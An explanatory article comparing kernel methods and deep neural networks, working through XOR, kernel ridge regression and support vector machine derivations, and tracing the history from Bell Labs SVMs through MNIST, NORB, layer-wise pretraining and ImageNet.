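# Kernel methods and deep networks: the usual contrast and where it breaks down

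## What is a kernel method, what is a deep network, and how are they usually contrasted?

Kernel methods and deep neural networks are two families of machine-learning models. Both start from n training examples, each an input x with a known answer y, and produce a function f that predicts the answer for new inputs. A kernel method predicts by comparing the new input with the training examples, using a similarity score that the user chooses before training. A deep network passes the input through a series of simple transformations, and training adjusts all of them.

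The best-known kernel method is the support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vladimir Vapnik invented it at Bell Labs in the late 1980s and early 1990s. According to Quanta Magazine's 2021 article *A New Link to an Old Model Could Crack the Mystery*, SVMs then dominated machine learning until 2012, when a deep network named AlexNet won an annual image-recognition competition. Kernel methods are now usually seen as mathematically elegant but limited, and deep networks as flexible but opaque, though their definitions overlap more than this contrast suggests.

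### Features, kernels and the XOR problem

Kernel methods and deep networks both extend the linear classifier, which computes a weighted sum w·x + b of its inputs and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign. With two inputs, the classifier separates the labels with a straight line. A standard example of a function it cannot compute is XOR ("exclusive or"), which labels (1, −1) and (−1, 1) as +1 because their coordinates differ, and (1, 1) and (−1, −1) as −1 because their coordinates agree. Each pair has its midpoint at the origin, so a linear function that was positive on the first pair and negative on the second would have to be both positive and negative at the origin, which is impossible.

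To get around this, we can use a feature map Φ, which turns an input x into a new list of numbers Φ(x), its feature vector, and apply the linear model to that list instead of the raw coordinates. For XOR, adding one feature, the product x₁x₂, is enough. It equals −1 when the coordinates differ and +1 when they agree, so the sign of −x₁x₂ always gives the right label.

Nobody needs help to write down one product. But with 100 inputs, the products of up to five of them number about 100 million, as Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, points out. A kernel makes the list unnecessary. Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola (2008), in *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning*, define a kernel as a function k(x, x′) of two inputs that equals the inner product of their feature vectors, ⟨Φ(x), Φ(x′)⟩. For two-dimensional inputs, one such function is the polynomial kernel of degree 2:

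k(x, x′) = (1 + x₁x₁′ + x₂x₂′)²

Expanding the square shows that this equals the inner product of two vectors of the form (1, √2x₁, √2x₂, x₁², x₂², √2x₁x₂). The last entry contains the product x₁x₂ that XOR requires. Any algorithm that uses its data only through inner products can therefore use the kernel trick, which replaces each inner product with k and so works with all six features without computing any of them.

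Using a kernel instead of computing the features explicitly saves more computation as the number of features grows. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), corresponds to an infinite list of features, yet computing it takes one distance and one exponential. It is also local, meaning that its value is near zero for inputs that are far apart relative to the width σ.

A similarity score k corresponds to some feature map exactly when, for every finite list of n inputs, the n by n table K of its values on all pairs is symmetric and satisfies Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼKᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for all numbers cᵢ. This table is the kernel matrix, which *Notes on Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (2025) and many other works call the Gram matrix. The inputs need not be vectors. Hofmann and colleagues describe kernels for strings, which count shared substrings, and others for trees and graphs.

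### How a kernel method fits its data

The functions a kernel method can produce are the weighted sums of kernel values k(·, z), for any choice of points z, and the limits of such sums. They form the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), and each kernel has exactly one. The norm ‖f‖ of a function f in this space is the length of the shortest weight vector that yields f as a linear function of the features.

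Most kernel methods penalise that norm, for a reason that an inequality in Mairal (2016), in *Towards Deep Kernel Machines*, makes plain:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖

If two inputs have nearby feature vectors, a function with a small norm must give them similar predictions. The penalty therefore discourages functions that change abruptly between inputs that are similar as measured by the kernel. For the Gaussian kernel, Hofmann and colleagues make this precise by splitting f into waves of different frequencies. The norm weights rapid oscillations far more heavily than slow ones, so it penalizes jagged functions more than smooth ones, though a different kernel would give different penalties.

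Searching an infinite-dimensional space of functions sounds hopeless, but the representer theorem reduces it to a finite problem. Suppose one minimises any loss on the training examples plus a penalty that increases with the norm. Then every minimiser has the form

f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

with one coefficient aᵢ per training example. The reasoning is short. Split the weight vector of f into a part built from the feature vectors of the training examples and a part at right angles to all of them. The second part has no effect on any training prediction, since its inner product with each training example is zero. It does add to the norm. The best function therefore has no such part.

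With squared error as the loss, the method is kernel ridge regression. It minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ‖f‖²

where λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Substituting the sum from the representer theorem leaves a problem in the n coefficients alone, and Vitale, Meanti and colleagues (2026), in *BLOKS*, give its solution as a linear system:

(K + λnI)a = y

Here y is the vector of training answers and I the identity matrix. Fitting the model means solving n linear equations in n unknowns.

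One can do this by hand for XOR. The kernel matrix of the four points under the degree-2 polynomial kernel has 9 on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else. Because the four labels sum to zero, the system gives a = y/(8 + 4λ), and the predictor is f(x) = −2x₁x₂/(2 + λ). As λ approaches zero, this becomes −x₁x₂, the function found above by inspection. A larger λ shrinks the predictions towards zero without changing their signs. Nobody had to pick out the product x₁x₂ as the relevant feature, but the method could use it only because the kernel already contained it.

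An SVM uses the same kind of sum but a different loss, which makes many of the coefficients exactly zero. The training examples with nonzero coefficients are called support vectors.

### How a deep network fits its data

A neural network builds its function in layers. Each hidden layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a simple nonlinear function σ, called the activation function. A common choice of σ replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In symbols, h₁ = σ(A₁x + b₁), h₂ = σ(A₂h₁ + b₂), and so on up to the last hidden layer, h(x). The output is f(x) = w·h(x) + b, sometimes followed by a final function that turns it into a probability. Without the nonlinearity, the layers would combine into a single linear function.

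Authors disagree about how many layers make a network deep. The textbook section *Feedforward Neural Networks* defines depth as the number of composed functions. Hanada requires at least two hidden layers and notes that others require many more. Training sets the weights in all of the layers, which is what matters for the comparison with kernels.

XOR again shows the mechanism. Hanada builds it from three threshold units in two layers. With coordinates of ±1, the first layer computes h₁ = sign(x₁ + x₂ + 1) and h₂ = sign(1 − x₁ − x₂). Both are +1 when the coordinates differ, and one is −1 when they agree. The first layer therefore maps the four original points to three, and the line h₁ + h₂ = 1 separates the labels.

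Those weights came from a person thinking about the problem. In practice gradient descent finds them. One defines a cost J, for instance the sum of squared errors on the training set, starts from some initial weights θ, and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the cost fastest:

θ → θ − ε ∂J/∂θ

The step size ε is the learning rate. Hanada compares the procedure to finding the lowest point of a landscape in the dark by letting a ball roll a little, stopping it, and letting it roll again. Large training runs usually compute each step from a random batch of examples rather than the whole set. The procedure also needs an activation function with a useful slope. Practitioners use smooth functions more often than a hard threshold, which is flat almost everywhere, so small changes to the weights don't reveal which direction to adjust them.

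Backpropagation uses the chain rule to compute the slope of the cost with respect to every weight, including weights many layers away from the output. In a network with one hidden layer, the slope for a first-layer weight is the product of the error at the output, the slope of the output unit, the second-layer weight connecting the hidden unit to the output unit, the slope of the hidden unit, and the input that the first-layer weight multiplies. Weights in the same part of the network share most of these factors. Backpropagation works backwards from the output, layer by layer, and reuses the shared factors, so a single backward pass yields all the slopes.

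Kernel ridge regression has a convex loss, while the loss of a deep network can have many local minima. Gradient descent has no general guarantee of finding the lowest one.

### Fixed features and learned features

The network's output, f(x) = w·h(x) + b, is a linear model whose feature vector, h(x), is the last hidden layer. Freezing the earlier layers and retraining only w, with a penalty on its length, would give a kernel method with kernel k(x, x′) = h(x)·h(x′). Deep learning trains the earlier layers too, so, in Hanada's words, "a kernel is also learned."

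The basic difference between the two families is when the features are settled, not linearity or the use of similarity scores. A standard kernel method has fixed features, meaning a representation of the input that the user chooses before seeing the labels. A draft textbook chapter, *Feedforward Deep Networks*, groups kernel machines with linear regression because the transformation of the data, though it may be nonlinear, is predefined. Deep networks do feature learning, meaning that the labels also shape the representation, because backpropagation carries the output error to every layer.

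A fixed representation can still be expressive. Hofmann and colleagues report that the Gaussian kernel can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region arbitrarily closely, and Hanada states the corresponding result for networks with a single hidden layer. Neither theorem bounds the number of examples or units needed, and most of the argument between advocates of kernel methods and advocates of deep networks is about those numbers.

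A fixed kernel can also ignore useful information. Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way leaves the Gaussian kernel's values unchanged, so the kernel makes no use of which pixels are neighbours. Hofmann and colleagues describe kernels that fix this by comparing image patches, but a person has to know about the problem and design a suitable kernel.

### The usual contrast as a set of claims

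The usual contrast between kernel methods and deep networks combines several claims, which different people made at different times and for different purposes. Each claim could be true or false independently of the others.

*Kernel methods are convex and well understood.* With a fixed kernel and a convex loss, the training problem is convex, as the linear system above shows, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. "Well understood" is a broader claim. Hofmann and colleagues wrote in 2008 that kernel methods have a "stronger mathematical slant" than earlier methods such as neural networks. In slides from 2016, Mairal, a kernel researcher at Inria, listed convex optimisation and a well-studied theory among the strengths of kernels, and reported "very little theoretical understanding" of convolutional networks, the deep networks most used for images. That was a fair description at the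 time, but it predates the 2017 and 2018 results that connected very wide networks to kernels.

*Kernel methods do not scale.* The kernel matrix for n training points has n² entries, which Mairal gives as the first drawback of kernels. Vitale and colleagues open their 2026 paper with the same complaint, but they direct it at exact solutions and then present an approximate one.

*Kernel methods lack depth.* Bengio and LeCun (2007), two pioneers of deep learning, give the fullest version of this claim in *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI*. They describe a kernel machine as one layer of fixed template matchers followed by one layer of trainable coefficients. In a talk the year before, LeCun (2006) called kernel machines "glorified template matchers" and predicted that they would not solve perception. The slides of LeCun (2008), *Deep Learning*, state that "kernel machines are shallow".

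The template image describes the Gaussian kernel accurately. Each training example serves as a template, k(x, xᵢ) measures the match, and aᵢ weights it. The image fits the polynomial kernel less well, since the XOR predictor above simplified to a single product in which no training example is visible. Bengio and LeCun make two arguments. First, shallow models may need far more units than deep ones to represent the same function, which applies equally to neural networks with a single hidden layer. Second, a local kernel bases each prediction mostly on nearby training examples, so it needs a great many examples to learn a function with many ups and downs. This second argument applies to the Gaussian kernel and its relatives, but not to kernels that aren't local.

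*Kernel methods cannot learn features.* In an inaugural lecture at the Collège de France, LeCun (2016) traced a traditional model of pattern recognition, a trainable classifier on top of fixed features or a fixed kernel, back to the late 1950s. Deep learning instead makes the entire machine trainable. Bengio and LeCun consider the older model laborious because experts must do new design work for each task. Mairal's slides list the separation of representation from learning as an advantage, perhaps because a single algorithm can then handle vectors, sequences and graphs. They also list it as a possible weakness, given the success of deep learning.

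This claim holds by definition for a kernel chosen without the labels. But the representer theorem does not require the kernel to be chosen that way. It applies to any kernel that is fixed before fitting starts, including one already adapted to the task.

*Deep networks are opaque.* Quanta Magazine calls a trained network "something of a black box" because there is generally no formula that gives its predictions without running it. In the same article, Mikhail Belkin, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, San Diego, likens a neural network to a Rube Goldberg machine, in which it is hard to tell which part is important. Both remarks are about the theory of how networks work. But a doctor or loan applicant who calls a model opaque usually means that nobody can explain why it gave a particular answer. A kernel method can be opaque in this second sense even when its theory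 is complete, because its answer may be a weighted sum over many thousands of training examples.

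## Why did support vector machines overtake neural networks in the 1990s?

The support vector machine was developed in Larry Jackel's neural-network group at Bell Labs, which in the early 1990s included LeCun, Bengio, Guyon, Vapnik and Corinna Cortes. Guyon recalls in *Data Mining History* that everybody was working on multilayer networks, and that her husband, Boser, was making dedicated hardware for them.

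### Two ideas from the 1960s

Vapnik shared an office with Guyon and kept pressing for a widest-margin algorithm he had invented in the 1960s. Guyon was already interested in such methods. In Paris in 1989 she had benchmarked neural networks against kernel methods, and that year two physicists working nearby, Marc Mézard and Werner Krauth, had published a margin algorithm. Boser programmed Vapnik's version in the three months before he and Guyon moved to Berkeley.

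The linear version had some success, and Vapnik suggested adding products of the inputs as extra features. Guyon instead proposed using a kernel, an idea she took from the potential function method that Aizerman, Braverman and Rozonoer had published in 1964. Its kernels fall off with distance from a training example, much as an electric potential does with distance from a charge. According to Guyon, Vapnik resisted at first because the three inventors had belonged to a competing team at his institute. Boser tried the kernel anyway, and it worked.

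Both ingredients were therefore more than twenty years old, and older than the 1986 papers that made backpropagation popular. The new step was to combine them, which Boser, Guyon and Vapnik did in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers* (1992).

### The margin and its dual

The two classes have labels y = +1 and y = −1, and the classifier is the sign of D(x) = w·Φ(x) + b, where Φ is the feature map. The points with D(x) = 0 form a flat boundary in feature space, and an example x lies at distance |D(x)|/‖w‖ from it. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example.

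Multiplying w and b by the same positive number doesn't move the boundary, so we can choose the scale at which the nearest examples have yD(x) = 1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖, and the widest margin comes from the smallest w:

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·Φ(xᵢ) + b) ≥ 1 for every i

Nobody can search directly for a w with infinitely many entries. Boser and his co-authors therefore turned to the dual problem, which has one unknown αᵢ ≥ 0, a Lagrange multiplier, for each training example. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian with respect to w to zero gives w = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢΦ(xᵢ). Substituting this back, and optimising over b as well, leaves

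maximise Σᵢ αᵢ − ½ Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼyᵢyⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) subject to αᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0

The features now appear only through the kernel. The solution also satisfies αᵢ(yᵢD(xᵢ) − 1) = 0 for every i, so an example beyond the margin must have αᵢ = 0. The support vectors, which have αᵢ > 0, lie exactly on the margin.

For XOR with the degree-2 polynomial kernel, symmetry makes the four αᵢ equal. The objective becomes 4α − 16α², which is largest at α = 1/8. The resulting predictor is −x₁x₂, which kernel ridge regression also approaches as its penalty goes to zero. The margin is √2, and all four points are support vectors.

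This version of the method needs a boundary that separates the training examples perfectly, and a single odd example near the boundary can shift it a long way. Boser and his co-authors saw a use for that sensitivity: the oddest examples tend to have the largest αᵢ, so a person can find the meaningless images in a database and delete them. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, instead allowed errors at a price. They gave each example a slack ξᵢ ≥ 0, the amount by which it may fall short of the margin. In the form that is now standard, the problem is

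minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ subject to yᵢD(xᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ

The dual stays the same except that no αᵢ may exceed C, which limits the influence of any one example. Cortes and Vapnik also considered minimising the number of training errors, but that problem is NP-complete and so impractical for large training sets. Minimising the sum of the slacks instead keeps the problem convex.

### Repeatable results, less expertise and a bound on error

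Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularise backpropagation, gave what he called the popular explanation for the switch in a 2012 course lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*. In that explanation, SVMs produced repeatable results, needed less expertise and had a much better theory.

SVMs gave repeatable results because their training problem has a single optimum. A neural network trained from different random starting weights can end up making different predictions. Boser and his co-authors considered the SVM's independence from initial conditions an important advantage. Theorists gave researchers another reason to worry about networks in the mid-1990s, when they proved that the training error of even a single neuron can have exponentially many local minima, though their proof relied on training sets that the neuron could not fit exactly.

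LeCun (2007), in *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, argued that local minima make gradient descent unreliable mainly when a network is small, and most of all when it is just large enough for the task. Larger networks also have many local minima, but many of these are equivalent, and training gives consistent results. Many researchers of the late 1980s and early 1990s had used small networks, so they saw backpropagation at its least reliable. A support vector machine's unique optimum is the best solution only for the chosen kernel and C, and Boser and his co-authors warned that the largest margin need not give the best predictions on new data.

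SVMs also required less expertise than neural networks. The user of an SVM chooses a kernel, usually with one parameter such as a degree or a width, and the constant C. Cortes and Vapnik's tests on postal digits suggest that even a poor choice could have little effect on accuracy. Raising the degree of the polynomial from 2 to 7 increased the number of features from about 33,000 to about 10¹⁶, yet the error rate stayed between 4.2% and 4.7%. Designing a network involved many more decisions. LeNet-5, the best known of LeCun's digit-reading networks, had several layers of different types and sizes, and its designers lowered the learning rate by hand on a fixed schedule over 20 passes through the data. They had developed the design through years of experiments with its predecessors.

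The bound on error comes from a leave-one-out test, which removes each training example in turn, retrains the classifier on the rest, and tests it on the removed example. If that example was not a support vector, removing it does not move the boundary, and the classifier still gets it right. Only support vectors can produce errors, so the error rate in this test is at most the number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. For data that the classifier can separate, Cortes and Vapnik state that the expected probability of error on new examples is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. This bound does not depend on the number of features, which answered the objection that a classifier with 10¹⁶ features ought to overfit.

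The bound was loose but not empty. Cortes and Vapnik trained ten classifiers, each of which told one digit from the other nine. On the postal data the bound was at most 3% for any one of them, against actual error rates of at most 1.5%. On a larger set of 60,000 digits, the classifier for the digit 9 had 2,765 support vectors, which gives a bound of 4.6%, while its actual error rate was 0.63%. (For XOR, where all four points are support vectors, the bound is a useless 100%.)

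The SVM also fitted a wider theory of learning. In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vapnik had treated learning as function estimation and derived from this the principle of structural risk minimisation, which balances training error against the capacity of the set of functions a learner can choose from. Cortes and Vapnik presented the margin as a way to control that capacity. Whether this theory explains why SVMs predict well is a separate question, but no comparable theory of multilayer networks was available.

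### Did SVMs win on accuracy?

Most of the early evidence comes from handwritten digits, and much of it from people who knew both methods well. Vapnik, Cortes and Guyon, for example, co-wrote the comparison *Learning Algorithms For Classification* with Le Cun, Jackel and others (1995).

Trained on 7,300 images from the US Postal Service, Cortes and Vapnik's best SVM had an error rate of 4.2%, compared with 5.1% for LeNet-1 and 6.6% for the best ordinary network with one hidden layer. LeNet-1 was an early convolutional network, a type that applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image and so has the arrangement of the pixels built in. The SVM result also relied on knowledge about handwriting, because Cortes and Vapnik had centred, straightened and smoothed the images. Schölkopf, Sung and colleagues (1997), in *Comparing support vector machines with Gaussian kernels to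 radial basis function classifiers*, later found that a Gaussian SVM beat another kind of network on the same postal data, one in which each hidden unit responds to inputs near a centre picked by a clustering algorithm.

The larger test became known as MNIST. It has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of digits, drawn from collections of the US standards agency NIST. In 1995, Cortes and Vapnik reached a 1.1% error rate on an early version of the test, using a degree-4 polynomial kernel and no preprocessing. They had two weeks for the benchmark, so they tried only one kernel. The researchers who ran the benchmark called the result remarkable because the SVM did not use the arrangement of the pixels.

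Burges and Schölkopf (1996), in *Improving the Accuracy and Speed of Support Vector Machines*, then built some knowledge of images into the SVM. Their "virtual support vector" method trains an SVM, makes slightly altered copies of its support vectors, such as digits shifted by a pixel, and trains again with the copies included. This cut the error rate from 1.4% to 1.0%.

The table lists the main MNIST results. The 2003 figures and the Gaussian SVM figure come from LeCun's 2007 talk.

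| Method | Date | Knowledge of images | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, degree-4 polynomial kernel | 1995 | none | 1.1% |
| SVM, Gaussian kernel | by 2007 | none | 1.4% |
| Network, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 1998 | none | 4.5% |
| Network, one hidden layer of 800 units | 2003 | none | 1.6% |
| Virtual SVM | 1996 | altered copies | 1.0% |
| Virtual SVM, improved version | 1998 | altered copies | 0.8% |
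| LeNet-5 | 1998 | convolution | 0.95% |
| LeNet-5 | 1998 | convolution, distorted copies | 0.8% |
| Network, one hidden layer of 800 units | 2003 | elastically distorted copies | 0.7% |
| Convolutional network | 2003 | convolution, elastically distorted copies | 0.4% |

The often-compared error rates of the Gaussian SVM (1.4%) and the ordinary network (1.6%) differ by 20 images out of 10,000. Chance alone moves each figure by about a tenth of a percentage point, so the difference is weak evidence for either method. The network's result also dates from 2003, when SVMs were already popular. Someone choosing between the two in 1998 would have seen error rates of 1.4% or less for an SVM, 4.5% for a network with one hidden layer, and about 3% for a network with two. SVMs were much more accurate than the networks most people knew how to train.

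Support vector machines did not beat convolutional networks at recognizing handwritten digits. LeNet-5 made fewer errors than any SVM that lacked knowledge of images, and when both methods were trained on altered digits in 1998, they tied at an error rate of 0.8%. A combination of three smaller LeNets, each trained with extra weight on its predecessors' mistakes, did slightly better, at 0.7%. In 2002 Dennis DeCoste and Bernhard Schölkopf reduced the error rate to 0.56% with a virtual SVM, and a convolutional network reached 0.4% the following year. Throughout this period, knowledge of images mattered at least as much as the choice between a kernel and a network. Training with elastic distortions, which warp digits as if they were drawn on rubber, more than halved the error rate of an 800-unit network.

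SVMs also took longer to read a digit. The ordinary SVM needed about 14 million multiplications and additions per image, roughly 35 times as many as LeNet-5. Burges and Schölkopf closed most of that gap by approximating the sum over support vectors with a shorter one, which made their SVM 22 times faster than the original at an error rate of 1.1%. For reading bank cheques, however, a convolutional network was already fast and accurate. According to *Between the Booms*, a Communications of the ACM column on the history of AI, NCR built the Bell Labs digit reader into its commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996.

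The SVM offered accuracy close to that of a specialised network without the work of designing one. This mattered most for problems where nobody had designed an equivalent of LeNet. A tutorial by Burges from the late 1990s lists applications to speaker identification, face detection, text categorisation and the detection of charmed quarks.

### Neural networks out of fashion

The inventors of the SVM presented it as related to neural networks rather than opposed to them. Cortes and Vapnik named it the "support-vector network" and drew it as a network with two layers. *Neural Networks and Other Numerical Learning Techniques for Pattern Recognition*, an abstract by LeCun, Bengio, Cortes, Vapnik and colleagues, classed both methods as gradient-based learning. A 2004 handout by Vapnik still listed SVMs, boosting and neural nets together as methods that can generalise in high-dimensional spaces.

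NIPS, the conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, began in 1987 as a meeting place for neural-network researchers. In December 2007 LeCun complained that its community had suffered an "acute convexivitis epidemic", in which people treated convexity as a virtue in any new model and had trouble moving beyond SVMs, logistic regression and a few kinds of graphical model. He blamed fear of methods that lacked convergence guarantees. He pointed out that engineers in speech and handwriting recognition had kept using non-convex models because they worked better.

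Neural-network research continued but became narrower. Bengio and LeCun wrote in 2007 that the vast majority of it had dealt with networks with a single hidden layer, because those with more than two or three layers were hard to train. Convolutional networks were one of the few exceptions. Bengio and LeCun were not neutral, since their own work had gone out of fashion, but the historical column in Communications of the ACM also describes neural networks as marginal from the mid-1990s until the 2010s.

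Some people had doubts about the change while it was happening. In 1998 the physicist David MacKay asked how Gaussian processes, a kernel method that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, could possibly replace neural networks, and whether the field had discarded something valuable. The replacement had some logic, because Radford Neal had shown that some networks turn into Gaussian processes as their hidden layer grows without limit. But enthusiasts had promoted neural networks as models that discover features, and a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel only smooths the data.

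MNIST could not settle MacKay's question, because even in 2003 an ordinary network, which learns its own features, did no better on plain digits than a Gaussian SVM, which does not learn features. LeCun's 2007 talk included a harder test, with 291,600 training images of objects that varied in position and stood against cluttered backgrounds. A Gaussian SVM working from the pixels had an error rate of 43.3%, compared with 7.8% for a convolutional network. When LeCun's team removed the network's last layer and trained an SVM on the remaining features, the error rate fell to 5.9%. The SVM could evidently classify the images well once it had suitable features. Those features came partly from training and partly from the convolutional design, which people had chosen with images in mind.

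## Why did the field turn to deep networks after 2006?

In 2006 convolutional networks held the record on handwritten digits, but few researchers could get any other kind of deep network to train well. That year Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee Whye Teh published a method for training ordinary deep networks. Six years later a deep network won the main competition in image recognition by about ten percentage points, and most of the field soon turned to deep networks.

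### Training one layer at a time

Hinton's method, layer-wise pretraining, starts without labels. It trains the first hidden layer on its own as a restricted Boltzmann machine, a model that assigns a probability to every possible input, and adjusts the weights to make the training images more probable. The outputs of that layer become the training data for a second such machine, and so on up the network. The method then adds an output layer and trains the whole network by backpropagation. As Bengio and LeCun point out, the result differs from an ordinary network only in its starting weights.

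Hinton and his co-authors reported an error rate of 1.25% on MNIST for a deep network with no built-in knowledge of images, compared with 1.4% for an SVM. That is a difference of 15 digits in 10,000, which could easily be due to chance. Bengio and LeCun list 0.95% for a version whose training finished with backpropagation. That is 45 fewer errors than the SVM made, a difference less likely to be due to chance.

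Bengio's group then investigated why pretraining helped. Replacing the Boltzmann machines with autoencoders, small networks that learn to reproduce their own input, gave similar results. Pretrained networks beat both shallow networks and deep networks with random starting weights. Using the labels to train each layer in turn worked less well, probably because a layer trained to predict the label on its own discards information that later layers could use. Bengio's group concluded that pretraining helped mostly by starting the optimisation near a better solution. Pretraining also helped convolutional networks a little. Applying it to the first layer of LeNet-6, a larger version of LeNet-5, lowered the network's error rate on MNIST from 0.70% to 0.60%.

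This kind of pretraining soon stopped being essential. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues, in Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland, trained ordinary deep networks on distorted digits with plain backpropagation and reached an error rate of 0.35%. They used a graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip designed for video games that performs many simple calculations at once. Schmidhuber's *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* takes this record as a sign that better use of hardware mattered more than better algorithms.

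### The case against kernel machines

Bengio and LeCun published their 2007 chapter in *Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, a book co-edited by DeCoste, who had set the SVM record on digits with Schölkopf. Bengio and LeCun discussed depth, local kernels and computing cost, and also bluntly classified research strategies. They used "defeatism" for designing features by hand for each new task and passing them to a standard model such as an SVM. They used "denial" for the belief that a Gaussian kernel is enough because it can approximate any function and theory bounds its errors. They recommended "optimism", a search for models that can learn many tasks with little hand design, but granted that defeatism often gave quick results from small amounts of labelled data.

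LeCun made the same case in talks. In his July 2009 slides, *Future Challenges*, he set the field the goal of matching a rat's intelligence. He again classed kernel methods as template matching, and thought they were very useful but could not reach that goal. He also wrote that pure backpropagation could not handle more than a few layers, so he did not think deep learning had solved its main problem.

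These talks were part of an organised effort. *La revanche des neurones* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of the controversy over neural networks, recounts that NIPS rejected the group's papers in 2007. The group set up its own session and bused participants to a Vancouver hotel, where LeCun gave his talk on the fear of non-convex loss functions. In Manyika and LeCun (2026), LeCun described himself, Hinton and Bengio as "trying to rekindle interest in neural networks".

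### The NORB experiment

LeCun's strongest evidence was NORB, the object-recognition test in which a convolutional network had easily beaten a Gaussian SVM. The images show 50 toy animals, human figures, airplanes, trucks and cars. LeCun's group photographed each toy with a pair of cameras from 162 viewpoints and under six kinds of lighting. Training used images of half the toys, and testing used images of the other half.

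The easier version of the test has 24,300 training pairs, with each toy centred on a plain background. For the harder version, the group varied the position, size, angle, brightness and contrast of the toys, put them on cluttered backgrounds and added a sixth category of images with no central object. This version has 291,600 training pairs and 58,320 test pairs. Random guessing among six equally common categories would give an error rate of 83%.

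The table shows the results that Bengio and LeCun report. They converted training times to those of a hypothetical computer with a single 1 GHz processor.

| Method | Error, plain | Training, plain | Error, cluttered | Training, cluttered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian SVM on pixels | 11.6% | 8 hours | 43.3% | 182 hours |
| Convolutional network, early in training | 10.4% | 1 hour | 16.4% | 7 hours |
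| Convolutional network, 14 passes through the data | 6.0% | 7 hours | 7.2% | 98 hours |
| Gaussian SVM on the network's features | 5.9% | network plus 1 hour | 5.9% | network plus 6 hours |

On the cluttered images, the network's error rate was less than half the SVM's after one pass through the data, which took seven hours. It reached its best error rate, 7.2%, in about half the SVM's training time. The trained network also classified a new image pair about 50 times faster, because the SVM had to compare each pair with about 14,600 support vectors.

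The Gaussian kernel did badly because it depends on the distance between two images, added up over all of their pixels, and most of the pixels in a cluttered image belong to the background. Two pictures of the same truck in front of different backgrounds can therefore be further apart than pictures of a truck and a cow in front of similar backgrounds. In his 2006 slides *Deep Learning for Generic Object Recognition*, LeCun wrote "OUCH!" beside the SVM's result and added that convexity, error bounds and representer theorems did not seem to help.

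But the experiment changed two things at once. The network learned its features from the labels, and its convolutions and pooling layers also built in knowledge of images. Pooling averages neighbouring outputs, which makes the result less sensitive to small shifts. The SVM received 23,328 numbers with no indication of which pixels were neighbours.

Separating the effect of feature learning from that of built-in knowledge about images would take two experiments that the chapter's NORB results don't include. One is a fully connected network, which learns features but has no built-in knowledge about images. The other is an SVM on hand-designed image features, which encode such knowledge but aren't learned.

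Kevin Jarrett, Koray Kavukcuoglu and colleagues in LeCun's group supplied part of the missing evidence in 2009 with *What is the Best Multi-Stage Architecture for Object Recognition?* They built a convolutional architecture with random filters and trained only a classifier on its outputs. On Caltech-101, a collection of photographs with about 30 training images per category, it classified almost 63% of the test images correctly. Training the filters as well raised this to just over 65%. With so few training examples, most of the accuracy came from the architecture. When its random filters are left untrained, the architecture computes fixed features, which a kernel method can use.

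### Speech recognition

Deep networks had their first large success outside image recognition in speech recognition. In 2009 Hinton's students used pretrained networks to identify individual sounds in recorded speech, and Microsoft, Google and IBM soon tried the idea on larger systems. In 2011 Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu at Microsoft tested a deep network on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations. With about 300 hours of training speech, the word error rate fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. The older kind of system needed about 2,000 hours to do as well.

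That older system modelled each sound with a mixture of Gaussian distributions, which is not a kernel method, and the deep network replaced the mixtures. The speech results showed that deep networks could work in a commercially important field, but they did not come from a comparison with SVMs.

### ImageNet

In 2009 Fei-Fei Li, Jia Deng and colleagues introduced ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs. They paid people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check the labels. From 2010 the project ran an annual competition with about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Each competing program named five categories for a photograph, and made an error if the correct one was not among them.

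Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton created AlexNet, the winning program of 2012. Its reported error rates differ because the team submitted more than one version.

| Year | Entry | Features | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Winner: NEC and the University of Illinois, linear SVMs | hand-designed | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Winner: Xerox, linear SVMs | hand-designed | 25.8% |
| 2012 | Runner-up: University of Tokyo, linear classifiers | hand-designed | 26.2% |
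| 2012 | AlexNet, one network | learned | 18.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, average of five networks | learned | 16.4% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, average of seven networks, two with extra training images | learned | 15.3% |

The winning entry averaged seven networks. Many histories instead use 16.4%, which is the best result without extra training images and so the fairest one to compare with the runner-up. A single network had an error rate of 18.2% on the competition's validation images, so averaging several networks accounts for about two points of the ten-point gap, and a single network would still have won easily. The photographs changed between years, but the AlexNet team also tested a network on the 2010 set, where its error rate was 17.0%, compared with 25.7% for the best published system with hand-designed features.

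Unlike in the NORB test, the SVM here also had knowledge of images, in the form of features that people had spent years designing. The Xerox system first summarised small patches of each photograph, for example by recording the directions in which brightness changed. It then combined the patches into a Fisher vector, a long list of numbers that describes how they differ from those of a typical photograph. The Fisher vector comes from the Fisher kernel, but a linear SVM can use the vector directly and avoid the kernel matrix.

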